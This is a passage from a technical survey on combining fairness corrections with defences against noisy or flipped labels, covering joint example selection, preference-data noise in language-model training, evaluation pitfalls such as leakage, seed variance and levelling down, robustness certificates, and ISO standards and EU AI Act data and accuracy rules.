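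$$\max_{p} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (L_{\max} - L_i)\, p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \le \tau n, \qquad \sum_{i \in (y,g)} p_i \le \lambda_{y,g} \sum_{i \in y} p_i \;\text{ for all } y, g$$

This is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Exact solutions take too long to compute during training, so Roh and colleagues use a greedy algorithm:

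1. Sort all examples from lowest to highest loss.
2. Go through the list and select each example unless it would break a limit. A group may run ahead of its cap as long as the excess is no larger than the number of places still unfilled.
3. If a group has fewer examples than its cap allows, increase their weight to make up the difference.
4. Train on the selected examples for one pass, then update the caps and start again.

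The update comes from FairBatch, the same team's earlier method for adjusting each group's share of the training batches. For equalized odds with two groups $g$ and $g'$, it compares their average losses on examples with the same label:

$$\lambda_{y,g} \leftarrow \lambda_{y,g} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\bar{L}_{y,g} - \bar{L}_{y,g'}\big)$$

The group with the higher loss gets a larger share of the next selection. The step size $\alpha$ was at most 0.001, so raising a cap from 10% to 11% takes at least ten passes.

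The 1,000-example calculation shows why caps can help. Its 90 high-loss examples were 45 from the majority, all wrongly labelled, and 45 from the minority, 40 correctly labelled and five not. Discarding 50 of the 90 at random left about 22 wrong labels and removed about 22 correctly labelled minority examples. With caps of 90% and 10%, matching the groups' shares of the data, the best selection discards 45 majority examples and five minority ones. The 45 are all the majority's wrong labels, which have the highest losses in that group. About four wrong labels remain, and the minority loses about four correctly labelled examples.

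This works because both groups have the same error rate. If all 50 wrong labels were in the minority group, the same caps would keep at least 45 of them and discard 45 correct majority examples. FairBatch could make this worse by raising the minority's cap, because wrong labels also raise a group's average loss.

### Joint and sequential methods compared

Roh and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression after flipping 10% of the training labels. They either chose the flips that would reduce accuracy most or flipped labels in only one group. The table shows the equalized-odds gap in percentage points, measured on clean test data. "Any" means that the flips could fall in any group:

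| Method | Synthetic: any / one group | COMPAS: any / one group | Adult: any / one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 55.7 / 40.5 | 12.3 / 66.8 | 7.0 / 9.5 |
| Trimming only | 42.4 / 31.5 | 14.5 / 57.3 | 8.7 / 14.4 |
| FairBatch only | 5.1 / 7.2 | 8.3 / 9.3 | 2.2 / 8.6 |
| Trimming, then FairBatch | 19.9 / 10.8 | 6.4 / 31.5 | 4.7 / 4.7 |
| Trimming, then a fairness penalty | 17.2 / 8.0 | 7.4 / 43.6 | 8.2 / 16.1 |
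| Joint selection | 6.4 / 4.0 | 4.4 / 8.4 | 2.9 / 4.7 |
| FR-Train, with clean validation data | 7.8 / 4.6 | 7.4 / 8.1 | 6.1 / 7.5 |

Joint selection had a smaller gap than trimming followed by FairBatch in five of the six tests and tied in the sixth. FairBatch on its own had the smallest gap in two tests, but its accuracy could be very low. When the goal was demographic parity on the synthetic data with one group's labels flipped, FairBatch was 52.6% accurate, compared with 72.0% for joint selection.

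The small gaps on COMPAS make the results look more useful than they are. With flips in any group, joint selection was only 52.1% accurate, compared with 50.3% for plain training. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone would be right at least half the time and have no gap.

FR-Train reached 62.0% accuracy on the same data, but only with a clean validation set. When 10% of the validation labels were also flipped, its accuracy fell to 50.2%, and trimming the validation set beforehand raised accuracy only to 53.1%. This seems to conflict with the earlier success of crowdsourced labels, far more of which were wrong. The explanation may be that the workers made different mistakes from the attacker. The noisy validation set had the same kind of damaging flips as the training data, so matching it would not have corrected them.

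Other tests suggest why the joint method did better. On the synthetic data with flips in any group, a version without the caps kept the fairness weights and still reselected examples after every pass. Its gap rose only from 6.4 to 7.0 points. Another version added a fairness penalty to the trimming step but finished trimming before FairBatch started, and its gap was 18.3 points. Repeating the selection as the model changed therefore seems to have mattered more than the caps. The caps had a larger effect on COMPAS, where removing them raised the gap from 4.4 to 11.0 points.

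Applying the methods in sequence seems good enough when the earlier step doesn't depend on the model. For example, MLClean can merge duplicate records once, because whether two records are duplicates has nothing to do with the model. Selecting examples by their loss is different, because the fairness correction changes the model and therefore the losses. A selection made before the correction can be out of date by the end of training.

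The evidence covers a narrow range of cases. The synthetic training set had 2,000 examples, COMPAS has about 5,300 records and Adult about 43,000. Roh and colleagues gave the algorithm the true share of correct labels, which a developer would have to estimate. They also used only logistic regression, which is too simple to memorize many wrong labels. A large neural network can fit every label, and a low loss then no longer shows that a label is right. Joint selection did not always produce the fairer model. For demographic parity on Adult with one group's labels flipped, it left a gap of 3.4 points, while trimming followed by a fairness penalty left 1.3.

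### Later methods need less information

Later work has relaxed several of these requirements, usually by replacing one source of information with another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, need neither a clean sample nor the share of wrong labels. They build on a selection rule by Mindermann and colleagues (2022), which scores each example by

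$$L(\theta_{\text{now}}; x_i, y_i) - L(\theta_{\text{ref}}; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{now}}$ is the model in training and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model trained on clean data. A mislabeled example might have a loss of 3 under both models, which gives a score of 0. A rare but correct example might have a loss of 3 under the model in training and 0.5 under the reference model, which gives a score of 2.5. The rule therefore separates these two kinds of example, which trimming does not, provided that the reference model is accurate on the rare group.

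Zhang and colleagues use CLIP as the reference model and correct for its bias based on how well labels drawn from the other group would fit each example. They tested the method on recognizing heavy makeup in photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the groups. With 40% of the labels flipped, the method was 85.2% accurate with a parity gap of 20 points, compared with 81.0% and 31 points when examples were chosen at random. CLIP alone was only 61.6% accurate, with a parity gap of 61 points, so even a poor reference model was useful. But the method still had a gap of 35 points in true-positive rates. The labels were also flipped at random, whereas CLIP may have the same biases that cause real labelling errors.

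Other methods don't need group labels in the training data. Many of these, like Just Train Twice, retrain with a focus on the examples that a first model gets wrong. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains why a noise-resistant loss doesn't protect this approach from wrong labels. A model trained with such a loss predicts the correct labels for mislabeled examples. These predictions don't match the given labels, so the examples count as mistakes and the retraining focuses on them too. The paper proposes correcting labels first, using those of similar examples.

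Jo and colleagues compared this kind of correction with their method, POTER, which weights examples by their similarity to a small reference set. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, worst-group accuracy was 85.3% for POTER, 68.9% for the nearest-neighbour method and 52.2% for group DRO. Without added noise, all three had been above 90%. When 60% of the minority groups' labels were wrong and all other labels were correct, worst-group accuracy was 7.5% for the nearest-neighbour method and 78.3% for POTER.

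| Method | Needs the share of correct labels | Needs clean labelled data | Needs group labels in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR-Train | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint selection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No, but needs a pretrained model | Yes |
| POTER | No | Yes, with group labels | No |

Recorded group labels may be wrong. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) uses CLIP to estimate how many are wrong, then trains a model that stays fair despite that much error. This worked better than replacing the group labels with CLIP's predictions.

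A fairness penalty can also help a model learn from data with wrong labels. *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data* (2023) found that existing methods for handling noisy labels improved results for some subpopulations at the expense of others. Adding a penalty for unequal performance generally improved results on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing pictures with real labeling errors rather than artificially added ones.

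Some methods correct training labels to make them fairer. *GFLC* (2025) proposes one such method and describes another, Fair-OBNC, which aims to bring the labels closer to demographic parity. This makes sense if prejudice caused the gap between groups' labels, but if the groups' base rates really differ, it would replace some correct labels with wrong ones.

Mathematical guarantees lag well behind the experiments. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) proves that, for a single artificial neuron, an efficient algorithm can handle arbitrary label noise and changes in the mix of groups at the same time, with an error within a constant factor of the best possible.

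### Combined methods for large language models

Reweighting and similar corrections can still help large models. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on tables of personal data and found that applying traditional bias-reduction methods to the data first improved the results. Selecting examples for pretraining is much harder. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) reports that principled methods are difficult to apply to trillions of words, so simple rules and approximate scores remain more practical.

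Most of the closely related work concerns preference data, which developers use after pretraining. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour the chosen answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for annotators' mistakes that assumes a known share $\epsilon$ of the choices are reversed. This is the corrected loss that Wang and colleagues used for biased labels, with equal error rates in both directions. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$, and eight of ten annotators choose answer $a$ while two choose answer $b$ by mistake. The average corrected loss then equals what the ordinary loss would be if all ten had chosen $a$.

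But the two annotators who chose $b$ may have actually preferred it. The correction would then teach the model to ignore their preference, just as trimming can discard a small group's correct examples. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which trains image generators, counts wrong labels as one kind of minority preference and reduces the influence of all such preferences so that the model follows those of the general public. By contrast, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) tells the model which group a user belongs to and trains it to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

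Estimates of the error rate depend on whether they separate mistakes from sincere disagreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used cleanlab to check HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, and flagged 39% of its 321,600 pairs as possibly wrong, though some of these may be sincere minority views. The paper also points out that annotators disagree more about ambiguous prompts, so a single error rate for the whole dataset is unrealistic.

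Several methods drop the fixed error rate or the assumption that everyone shares the same preferences:

- *PORT* (2026) reweights individual words or word pieces. It criticizes filters that discard a whole pair of answers when only part of it is corrupt.
- Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train for the worst case within a range of possible preferences, because preferences vary between regions and demographic groups. *TPO* (2026) applies a similar idea at several levels.
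- *$\phi$-DPO* (2026) limits the influence of any one subset of the preference data. Its performance stayed stable with up to 15% added noise.

Training for the worst case could amplify wrong labels, as it did on COMPAS. $\phi$-DPO comes closest to treating fairness and noise together, but it treats fairness as balance between parts of the data, which need not correspond to protected groups.

With preference data, unlike a table of loan records, a developer can check whether an unusual choice was a mistake by showing the annotator the same pair of answers again later, with the order reversed. An annotator who clicked the wrong button will usually choose differently the second time, while one with an unusual preference will usually choose the same answer again.

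## Measuring the trade-offs

A developer who wants to know whether a combined pipeline works has to compare it with each of its methods used alone, as well as with ordinary training. In the tests of joint selection on synthetic data, FairBatch alone reduced the equalized-odds gap from 55.7 to 5.1 points, while trimming followed by FairBatch reduced it only to 19.9 points. Adding trimming to FairBatch therefore widened the gap, even though trimming alone narrowed it.

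### What a test has to contain

For two methods, the minimum is a run with neither, a run with each alone, and runs with both in every order that makes sense. Let $M_0$ be the gap with neither method, $M_1$ and $M_2$ the gaps with one method each, and $M_{12}$ the gap with both. The interaction between the methods is

$$I = M_{12} - M_1 - M_2 + M_0$$

If $I$ is zero, the separate effects add up. On COMPAS, with label flips in any group, the gap was 12.3 points with neither method, 14.5 with trimming, 8.3 with FairBatch and 6.4 with both. The interaction is −4.1, so the gap with both methods was about four points smaller than it would have been if the separate effects had added up. But $I$ is calculated from four measurements, so its random error is about twice that of a single one. The gaps varied by roughly two points between runs, so the apparent benefit may be chance.

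The number of runs grows quickly. Three optional steps that can go in any order give 16 possible pipelines, and testing each at four noise levels with ten random seeds takes 640 runs. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as how the software splits the data.) *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) is one of the few studies to combine methods systematically at three stages of the pipeline. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes its results for 60 combinations on four datasets. Combining methods usually improved fairness and lowered accuracy compared with single methods, though adding another method did not always do either. *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that once a developer had corrected the training data, a further correction during or after training typically had little effect. Both studies combined only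 fairness methods, so they provide little evidence about adding data cleaning or adversarial training.

Testing at a single noise level can also mislead. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compared methods on face photographs with two amounts of label bias. With the smaller amount, ordinary training had a parity gap of 6.2 points, and four existing methods did worse, with gaps of 6.8 to 9.9. With twice as much bias, ordinary training had a gap of 25.2 points, and two of those methods did better, with gaps of 22.5. Tests should also include clean data, because correcting labels that are already right can do harm. Results depend on the kind of damage as well. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias affected fairness much more than underrepresentation did.

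### Test labels that share the training data's bias

Random errors in test labels make methods look more alike but do not change which one looks better. If a share $\nu$ of the labels is wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$a' = \nu + (1 - 2\nu)\,a$$

With 10% of labels wrong, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become 82% and 74%.

Systematic errors in test labels can change which model appears more accurate, and so create a false trade-off between fairness and accuracy or hide a real one. In the earlier hiring example, accepting the 15 overlooked applicants lowered recorded accuracy but raised real accuracy. Now suppose two models differ only in their decisions about 20 of 200 applicants, whom the fairer model accepts and the other rejects. If the records mark all 20 as qualified but only five are, the fairer model's recorded accuracy is 10 percentage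 points higher than the other's, but its real accuracy is 5 points lower.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested the trade-off between fairness and accuracy on 856 school records that contain both pupils' actual results and people's predictions of them. They trained models on the predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against other predictions of the same kind, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods whose trade-off looked best on the predictions did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and actual results may also be biased, but few datasets contain both kinds of label.

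Demographic parity avoids part of this problem because it does not use labels. *How to be fair?* (2024) shows that selection bias in the test data can still distort the parity gap.

### Leakage and untuned models

A developer also has to keep the test data out of every decision made before testing. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code of an earlier comparison of fairness methods by Friedler and colleagues. The code used results on the test data to choose the methods' settings, and it handled missing values before splitting off that data. It also tuned the fairness methods but not the ordinary models underneath them, and deleted every incomplete record.

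Choosing a setting by its results on the test data makes it look better than it is. Suppose 20 settings all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 4.4 points on average.

FairPrep is software that prevents such mistakes by running the steps in a set order. It splits the data first, then uses only the training rows to learn how to fill in missing values and rescale numbers. Next, it applies any correction to the training data, trains the models, and lets the developer choose among them on a separate validation set. It evaluates only the chosen model on the test data. The test rows are filled in and rescaled just as future applicants' data would be, but a developer shouldn't delete the ones that are hard to process.

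In 1,344 runs on the German credit data, tuning the ordinary models often raised accuracy and made the fairness results vary less between the 16 seeds. Schelter and colleagues suggest that untuned models may explain much of the instability in earlier studies. In another test on the promotion records of 118 firefighters, logistic regression often did worse than guessing because its numeric inputs had not been rescaled. A fairness method that seemed to improve such a model might only be compensating for the missing rescaling.

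### What the large benchmarks found

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 17 methods on eight tasks from five datasets. The 17 methods cover 12 algorithms, because they ran three of the algorithms with several settings and counted each setting separately. They used 11 measures of performance, such as accuracy and precision, and four measures of fairness.

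| Significant change | Share of cases | Range across measures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance worsened | 53% | 42% to 66% |
| Fairness improved | 46% | 24% to 59% |
| Both worsened | 25% | – |

Even the most successful method had the best trade-off in only 30% of cases. The shares measure how often a change was statistically significant, not how large the losses were.

Developers need a baseline to judge whether a loss of accuracy is excessive. Defrance and colleagues describe one, Fairea, which changes a model's answers at random until the groups' results are closer together. A method that loses more accuracy than Fairea for the same improvement in fairness is not worth using. Defrance and colleagues also cite a much more demanding comparison by Cruz and Hardt, who found that correcting the data or the training never beat taking the best available classifiers and setting a separate threshold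 for each group.

The results depend heavily on what a benchmark measures. In Defrance and colleagues' tests of yes-or-no decisions, separate thresholds matched the ordinary model's accuracy of 78.8% under a tight parity limit for two groups. But when the researchers judged the underlying scores, the same method fell from 81.2% to 69.5% on AUROC, which measures how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

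Even the choice of decision threshold can change whether a method appears to improve fairness. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) used a version of the Adult data to test a method that removes information about group membership from a model's internal representation. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the method reduced the gap in error rates from 39 points to 6, but at thresholds of around 0.2, chosen to balance the two kinds of error, it increased the gap from 28 points to 40.

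### Is the conflict between fairness and robustness inevitable?

In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what causes these trade-offs. They used three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German credit), two protected attributes in each, 12 fairness methods and 12 measures. Two of the measures concerned performance, six fairness and four robustness.

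They treated each method as a dial by applying it to anything from none to all of the training data, and trained neural networks at many settings. An algorithm then inferred a causal graph, a diagram with 46 nodes whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. From the graph, they estimated how switching on method $T$ changes a measure $X$:

$$\mathrm{effect}_X = \mathbb{E}[X \mid do(T=1)] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid do(T=0)]$$

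The notation $do(T=1)$ means switching the method on, rather than observing cases where it is already on. Ji and colleagues count a trade-off when a method improves one measure and worsens another. With sex as the protected attribute in the Adult dataset, accuracy and demographic parity conflicted under eight of the 12 methods. In COMPAS and German credit, they conflicted under three.

Ji and colleagues conclude that trade-offs between fairness and robustness are "inevitable", but their evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. The paper prints these results only for the German data, which cover 1,000 people. It lists 22 pairs of measures for each of two protected attributes, which makes 44 combinations. On average, two of the 12 methods produced a conflict in each combination, and never more than five did. In six combinations, none did. Two of the four robustness measures concern privacy,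 because they involve attacks that guess whether a person's record was in the training data.

The definition of a trade-off adds to the difficulty because it considers only the direction of each effect, so a tiny loss counts as much as a large one. If two estimated effects were pure noise, they would point in opposite directions half the time. The causal graphs are also uncertain. They have 138 arrows on average, but the six graphs share only 14. Six doctoral students who reviewed parts of the graphs disputed between 2% and 10% of the arrows, which suggests the graphs are plausible but doesn't test them against known causes.

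Even a larger experiment of this kind could not prove that a trade-off is inevitable, because it would test only some methods. A proof would have to cover every attainable model, as the impossibility results for conflicting fairness definitions do. Ji and colleagues' own search for good combinations also gives reason to doubt that trade-offs are inevitable. On COMPAS, their chosen combination raised accuracy by one point while cutting the parity gap between the sexes from 15.8 points to 0.9. That search didn't include robustness, but the interventions by Sun and colleagues that Cresswell cites supported both fairness and robustness. Some fairness methods do harm robustness, so the evidence supports measuring it whenever a developer adds one.

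### Levelling down and per-group rates

Suppose two groups each have 100 qualified applicants, and a classifier accepts 90 of them in group A and 70 in group B. Several very different changes would close the gap:

| Change | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Gap | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | 20 | 160 |
| B rises to A's level | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| They meet in the middle | 80 | 80 | 0 | 160 |
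| A falls to B's level | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 |
| Both fall | 65 | 65 | 0 | 130 |

If a report gave only the gap, the last four rows would look equally good. Yet nobody in B benefits in the last two rows, and in the last row B's qualified applicants are worse off than before. A report should therefore give the rates for each group along with every gap.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens with tables of personal data, testing eight methods on 44 tasks with 20 runs each. In the 32 tasks with one protected attribute, the methods lowered the privileged group's true-positive rate in 51% of cases. They raised the other group's rate in 55% and lowered it in only 4%. Reweighting, for example, lowered the privileged group's average rate from 70.4% to 64.6% and raised the other group's from 60.5% to 66.1%. This is closer to the middle row of the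 table than to levelling down, which earlier studies had found in image and text tasks. Individual cases can be much more severe than the averages. In one task, a method called FairSMOTE reduced the privileged group's true-positive rate from 53.9% to 18.2%.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found levelling down in US census data. Setting thresholds to meet equalized odds narrowed the gap between groups defined by race and sex by 8.7 points, but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off group. Part of that loss arose because the method aimed for balanced accuracy, but balanced accuracy also fell, by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group.

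The two studies may disagree because they count different things as a benefit. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, an older equalized-odds method raised the unprivileged group's true-positive rate from 60.5% to 63.1% and its false-positive rate from 22.9% to 28.7%. More people in the group received a favourable decision, which Chen and colleagues treat as a gain. But if half of the group were qualified, the model's accuracy for the group would have fallen by 1.6 points. Reporting both rates shows the benefit to applicants and the extra mistakes.

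Developers can also rule out levelling down in advance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that could equalize who saw an important advertisement by showing it to fewer people. Levelling down disappeared when the simulation required the platform to show the advertisement as often as before.

### Small groups and random seeds

A gap may also shrink by chance. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a method called GapReg reduced a gap on CelebA from 6.8 to 5.9 points while the worst group's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. The method's gap had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, as large as the improvement, so what looks like mild levelling down may be noise.

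Small groups make the uncertainty worse. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of truly positive people in the test data, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap in true-positive rates is

$$(\mathrm{TPR}_A - \mathrm{TPR}_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_A(1-\mathrm{TPR}_A)}{n_A} + \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_B(1-\mathrm{TPR}_B)}{n_B}}$$

Suppose the rates are 80% among 1,000 qualified people in A and 70% among 50 in B. The gap is 10 points, give or take 13, so the data are compatible with B being slightly better off. Testing ten times as many people from A would hardly reduce this uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from B. To narrow the margin to five points, the developer needs about 430 qualified people from B. If only a fifth of B's applicants are qualified, the developer has to test more than 2,100 applicants from B.

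Repeating the training doesn't solve this problem. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a fairness correction for an early-warning system with 20 seeds, and the results by gender never changed. But the group of people of unknown gender had only 42 members, and its true-positive rate of 66.7% appears to come from the same 18 people in every run, 12 of whom were correctly identified. With so few people, the confidence interval is roughly 44% to 84%.

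In other systems, the seed matters a great deal. If a measure has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, two single runs have to differ by about $2.77\sigma$ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$, a developer needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each method. With a standard deviation of 5 points, two single runs would have to differ by 14 points, and detecting a true difference of 5 points would take 16 runs of each method. Rivas and Frank, whose true-positive gaps varied by about this much, used three runs.

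*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) made this calculation for speech models. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in one measure of disparity between accents would take 94 runs per configuration. The paper calls this figure accurate only to an order of magnitude, since the estimate of $\sigma$ came from six runs, and concludes that it is more runs than anyone will pay for.

### Audits with incomplete group records

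An audit compares several candidate methods and recommends one. Tomar tested whether missing records of race and sex change the recommendation, using four prediction tasks, 28 ways of splitting the data and five random seeds. Hiding some or all of the records changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. But two audits with complete records and different seeds disagreed in 53.8% of comparisons. Because the recommendation was unstable even with complete records, the 37.3% figure alone doesn't show that missing records caused the changes.

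The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a new seed also drew a different sample of people, while the audits with missing records kept the same one. A limitation that matters more in practice is that Tomar hid the records only from the methods, and still used complete records to measure the gaps and choose a winner. A real auditor wouldn't have complete records at that stage either. Suppose a company knows that 80 applicants belong to group B and accepted 40 of them. Another 20 applicants didn't state their group, and the company accepted ten of them. If ten of those 20 belong to B, the group's true acceptance rate could be anything from 44% to 56%.

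With every group record hidden, two of the five candidates, which depend on those records, produced exactly the same model as ordinary training. The recommendation changed in 43.7% of comparisons when identical models were counted once. Counting them separately inflated the figure to 60.2%.

Tomar proposes that audits disclose nine things. They should state which methods the auditor compared, how the auditor chose between them and which ones gave identical predictions. They should also state how much the result varies between reruns, how many group records are missing and whether some groups lose more records than others. The last three items are the gaps for combined groups such as Black women, the accuracy for the worst-off group and which group that is. The identity of the worst-off group can be unstable. It changed in 73% of cases where threshold-setting had made some combined group worse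 off, but it also changed in 58% of comparisons between reruns of ordinary training.

### What a certificate guarantees

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee that covers every change within a stated limit. For example, randomized smoothing can certify that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer for a given picture. A developer can then count how many pictures in each class have such a guarantee.

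Shah and colleagues' GF-Score splits an existing robustness score by class. If $p_y$ is the model's confidence in the correct class and $p_j$ its confidence in another, the score for one picture is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y - \max_{j \ne y} p_j,\; 0\Big\}$$

A picture with confidences of 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.63, and a misclassified one scores zero. Shah and colleagues interpret the score as a lower limit on the size of the change needed to fool the model, and they average it within each class. Two of the five ImageNet models they tested had a class whose average rounded to zero, though both models had positive overall scores.

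They also report that more robust models have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. This is true of the difference in scores, but not of relative inequality. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the one with the highest overall score had a gap of 0.32 between its best and worst classes, compared with 0.11 for one of the weakest. Yet its worst class scored 0.34, more than twice the score of the weak model's best class. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of relative inequality, was lower, at 0.11 compared with 0.19.

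Although the scores are called "certified", they are estimates with a margin of error. With 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes, the guaranteed margin is 0.069, and in seven of the 17 models the worst class scored less than that. With ImageNet's standard test set, which has 50 pictures in each of 1,000 classes, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.41. A class's average score also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular picture, since some pictures can score zero even when the class scores well.

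The scores are also unreliable as distances because they depend on temperature, a setting that rescales a model's confidence without changing which class comes first. When Shah and colleagues adjusted it, one ImageNet model's score rose from 0.28 to 0.58, although the model was no harder to fool. A low enough temperature would give every correctly classified picture the maximum score of 1.25. The adjusted scores are still useful for comparing models, since they ranked them much as standard attacks did. But guaranteeing a distance would require proving a limit on how quickly the model's confidence can change as the picture changes.

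Certificates can also cover errors in the data, much as the audit in *From Fragile to Certified* covers changes of population. For wrong labels, a simple version needs only arithmetic. Suppose the records list 50 qualified applicants in group B, of whom the classifier accepts 40, and its true-positive rate for group A is 85%. B's recorded rate is 80%, which suggests a gap of 5 points. If at most five of those 50 people are really unqualified, and the records include everyone in B who is qualified, B's true rate lies between 78% and 89%. The gap is then at most about 7 points in A's favour or 4 points in B's. This guarantee depends on the limit of five errors, which the developer can't confirm from the records alone, so somebody has to recheck a sample of the applicants.

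## Standards and laws on data quality, bias and robustness

Standards and laws on data quality, bias and robustness set out which properties developers should check and record, but rarely specify what result is good enough. None of the main international standards sets a numerical limit. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on all three, but leaves most of the numbers to the company that builds the system.

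### International standards

Most of the relevant standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Companies follow them voluntarily unless a contract or law requires it. TR stands for technical report, which gives information but contains no requirements, and TS stands for technical specification, a less settled form of standard.

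| Document | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Data quality | Measures |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 and 5259-4 | Data quality | A process for managing it |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias | Descriptions of measures |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Bias in classification and regression | A process, with techniques for reducing bias |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Methods for measuring or proving it |
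| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages AI | A process that outside auditors can certify |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risks from AI | A voluntary process |

ISO (2024) describes ISO/IEC 5259-2 as a data quality model with a set of measurable characteristics. A simple measure of completeness, for example, is the share of values that are present. A company can report that 97% of its income fields are filled, but it has to decide for itself whether 97% is enough. It could raise the figure to 100% by filling every blank with the median, but this would add no information about the people whose incomes are missing.

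Part 3 of the series sets requirements for managing data quality but defines no detailed process, methods or metrics, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC 5259-3:2024* (2024). Part 4 adds a process framework. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), the draft European version, describes it as common approaches for organizations of any type or size.

TR 24027 covers several fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds, but does not recommend one over the others. Since these two generally conflict when base rates differ between groups, a developer could cite the report in support of either. TS 12791 covers ways to reduce bias at each stage of a system's life.

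The first part of the 24029 series reviews statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. The second covers formal methods, which prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range. As with other certificates, the guarantee depends on the range, which the developer chooses.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and records for its AI systems. A certificate shows that the company has such a management system, not that any particular model is fair or accurate.

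The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its framework in 2023. It organizes the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It deals with conflicts between goals more directly than the other documents in the table. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics of trustworthy AI one at a time won't make a system trustworthy, and that trade-offs are usually involved. But it leaves each organization to settle those trade-offs and decide how much risk to tolerate.

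### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its most detailed duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) reproduces most of its text. Training, validation and testing data must suit the system's purpose, be "sufficiently representative", and have as few errors and gaps as possible. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and take account of the place and setting in which it will be used. Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate measures"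 against them.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, it must also include protection against data poisoning and adversarial examples.

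Neither article sets a numerical threshold or ranks the goals. Words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" let the same text apply to a credit model and an X-ray model, but leave providers unsure when they have done enough.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A provider can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without some information about ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data, but not sex or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

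Processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the data have strong privacy protection such as pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
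- The company records why it needed the data.

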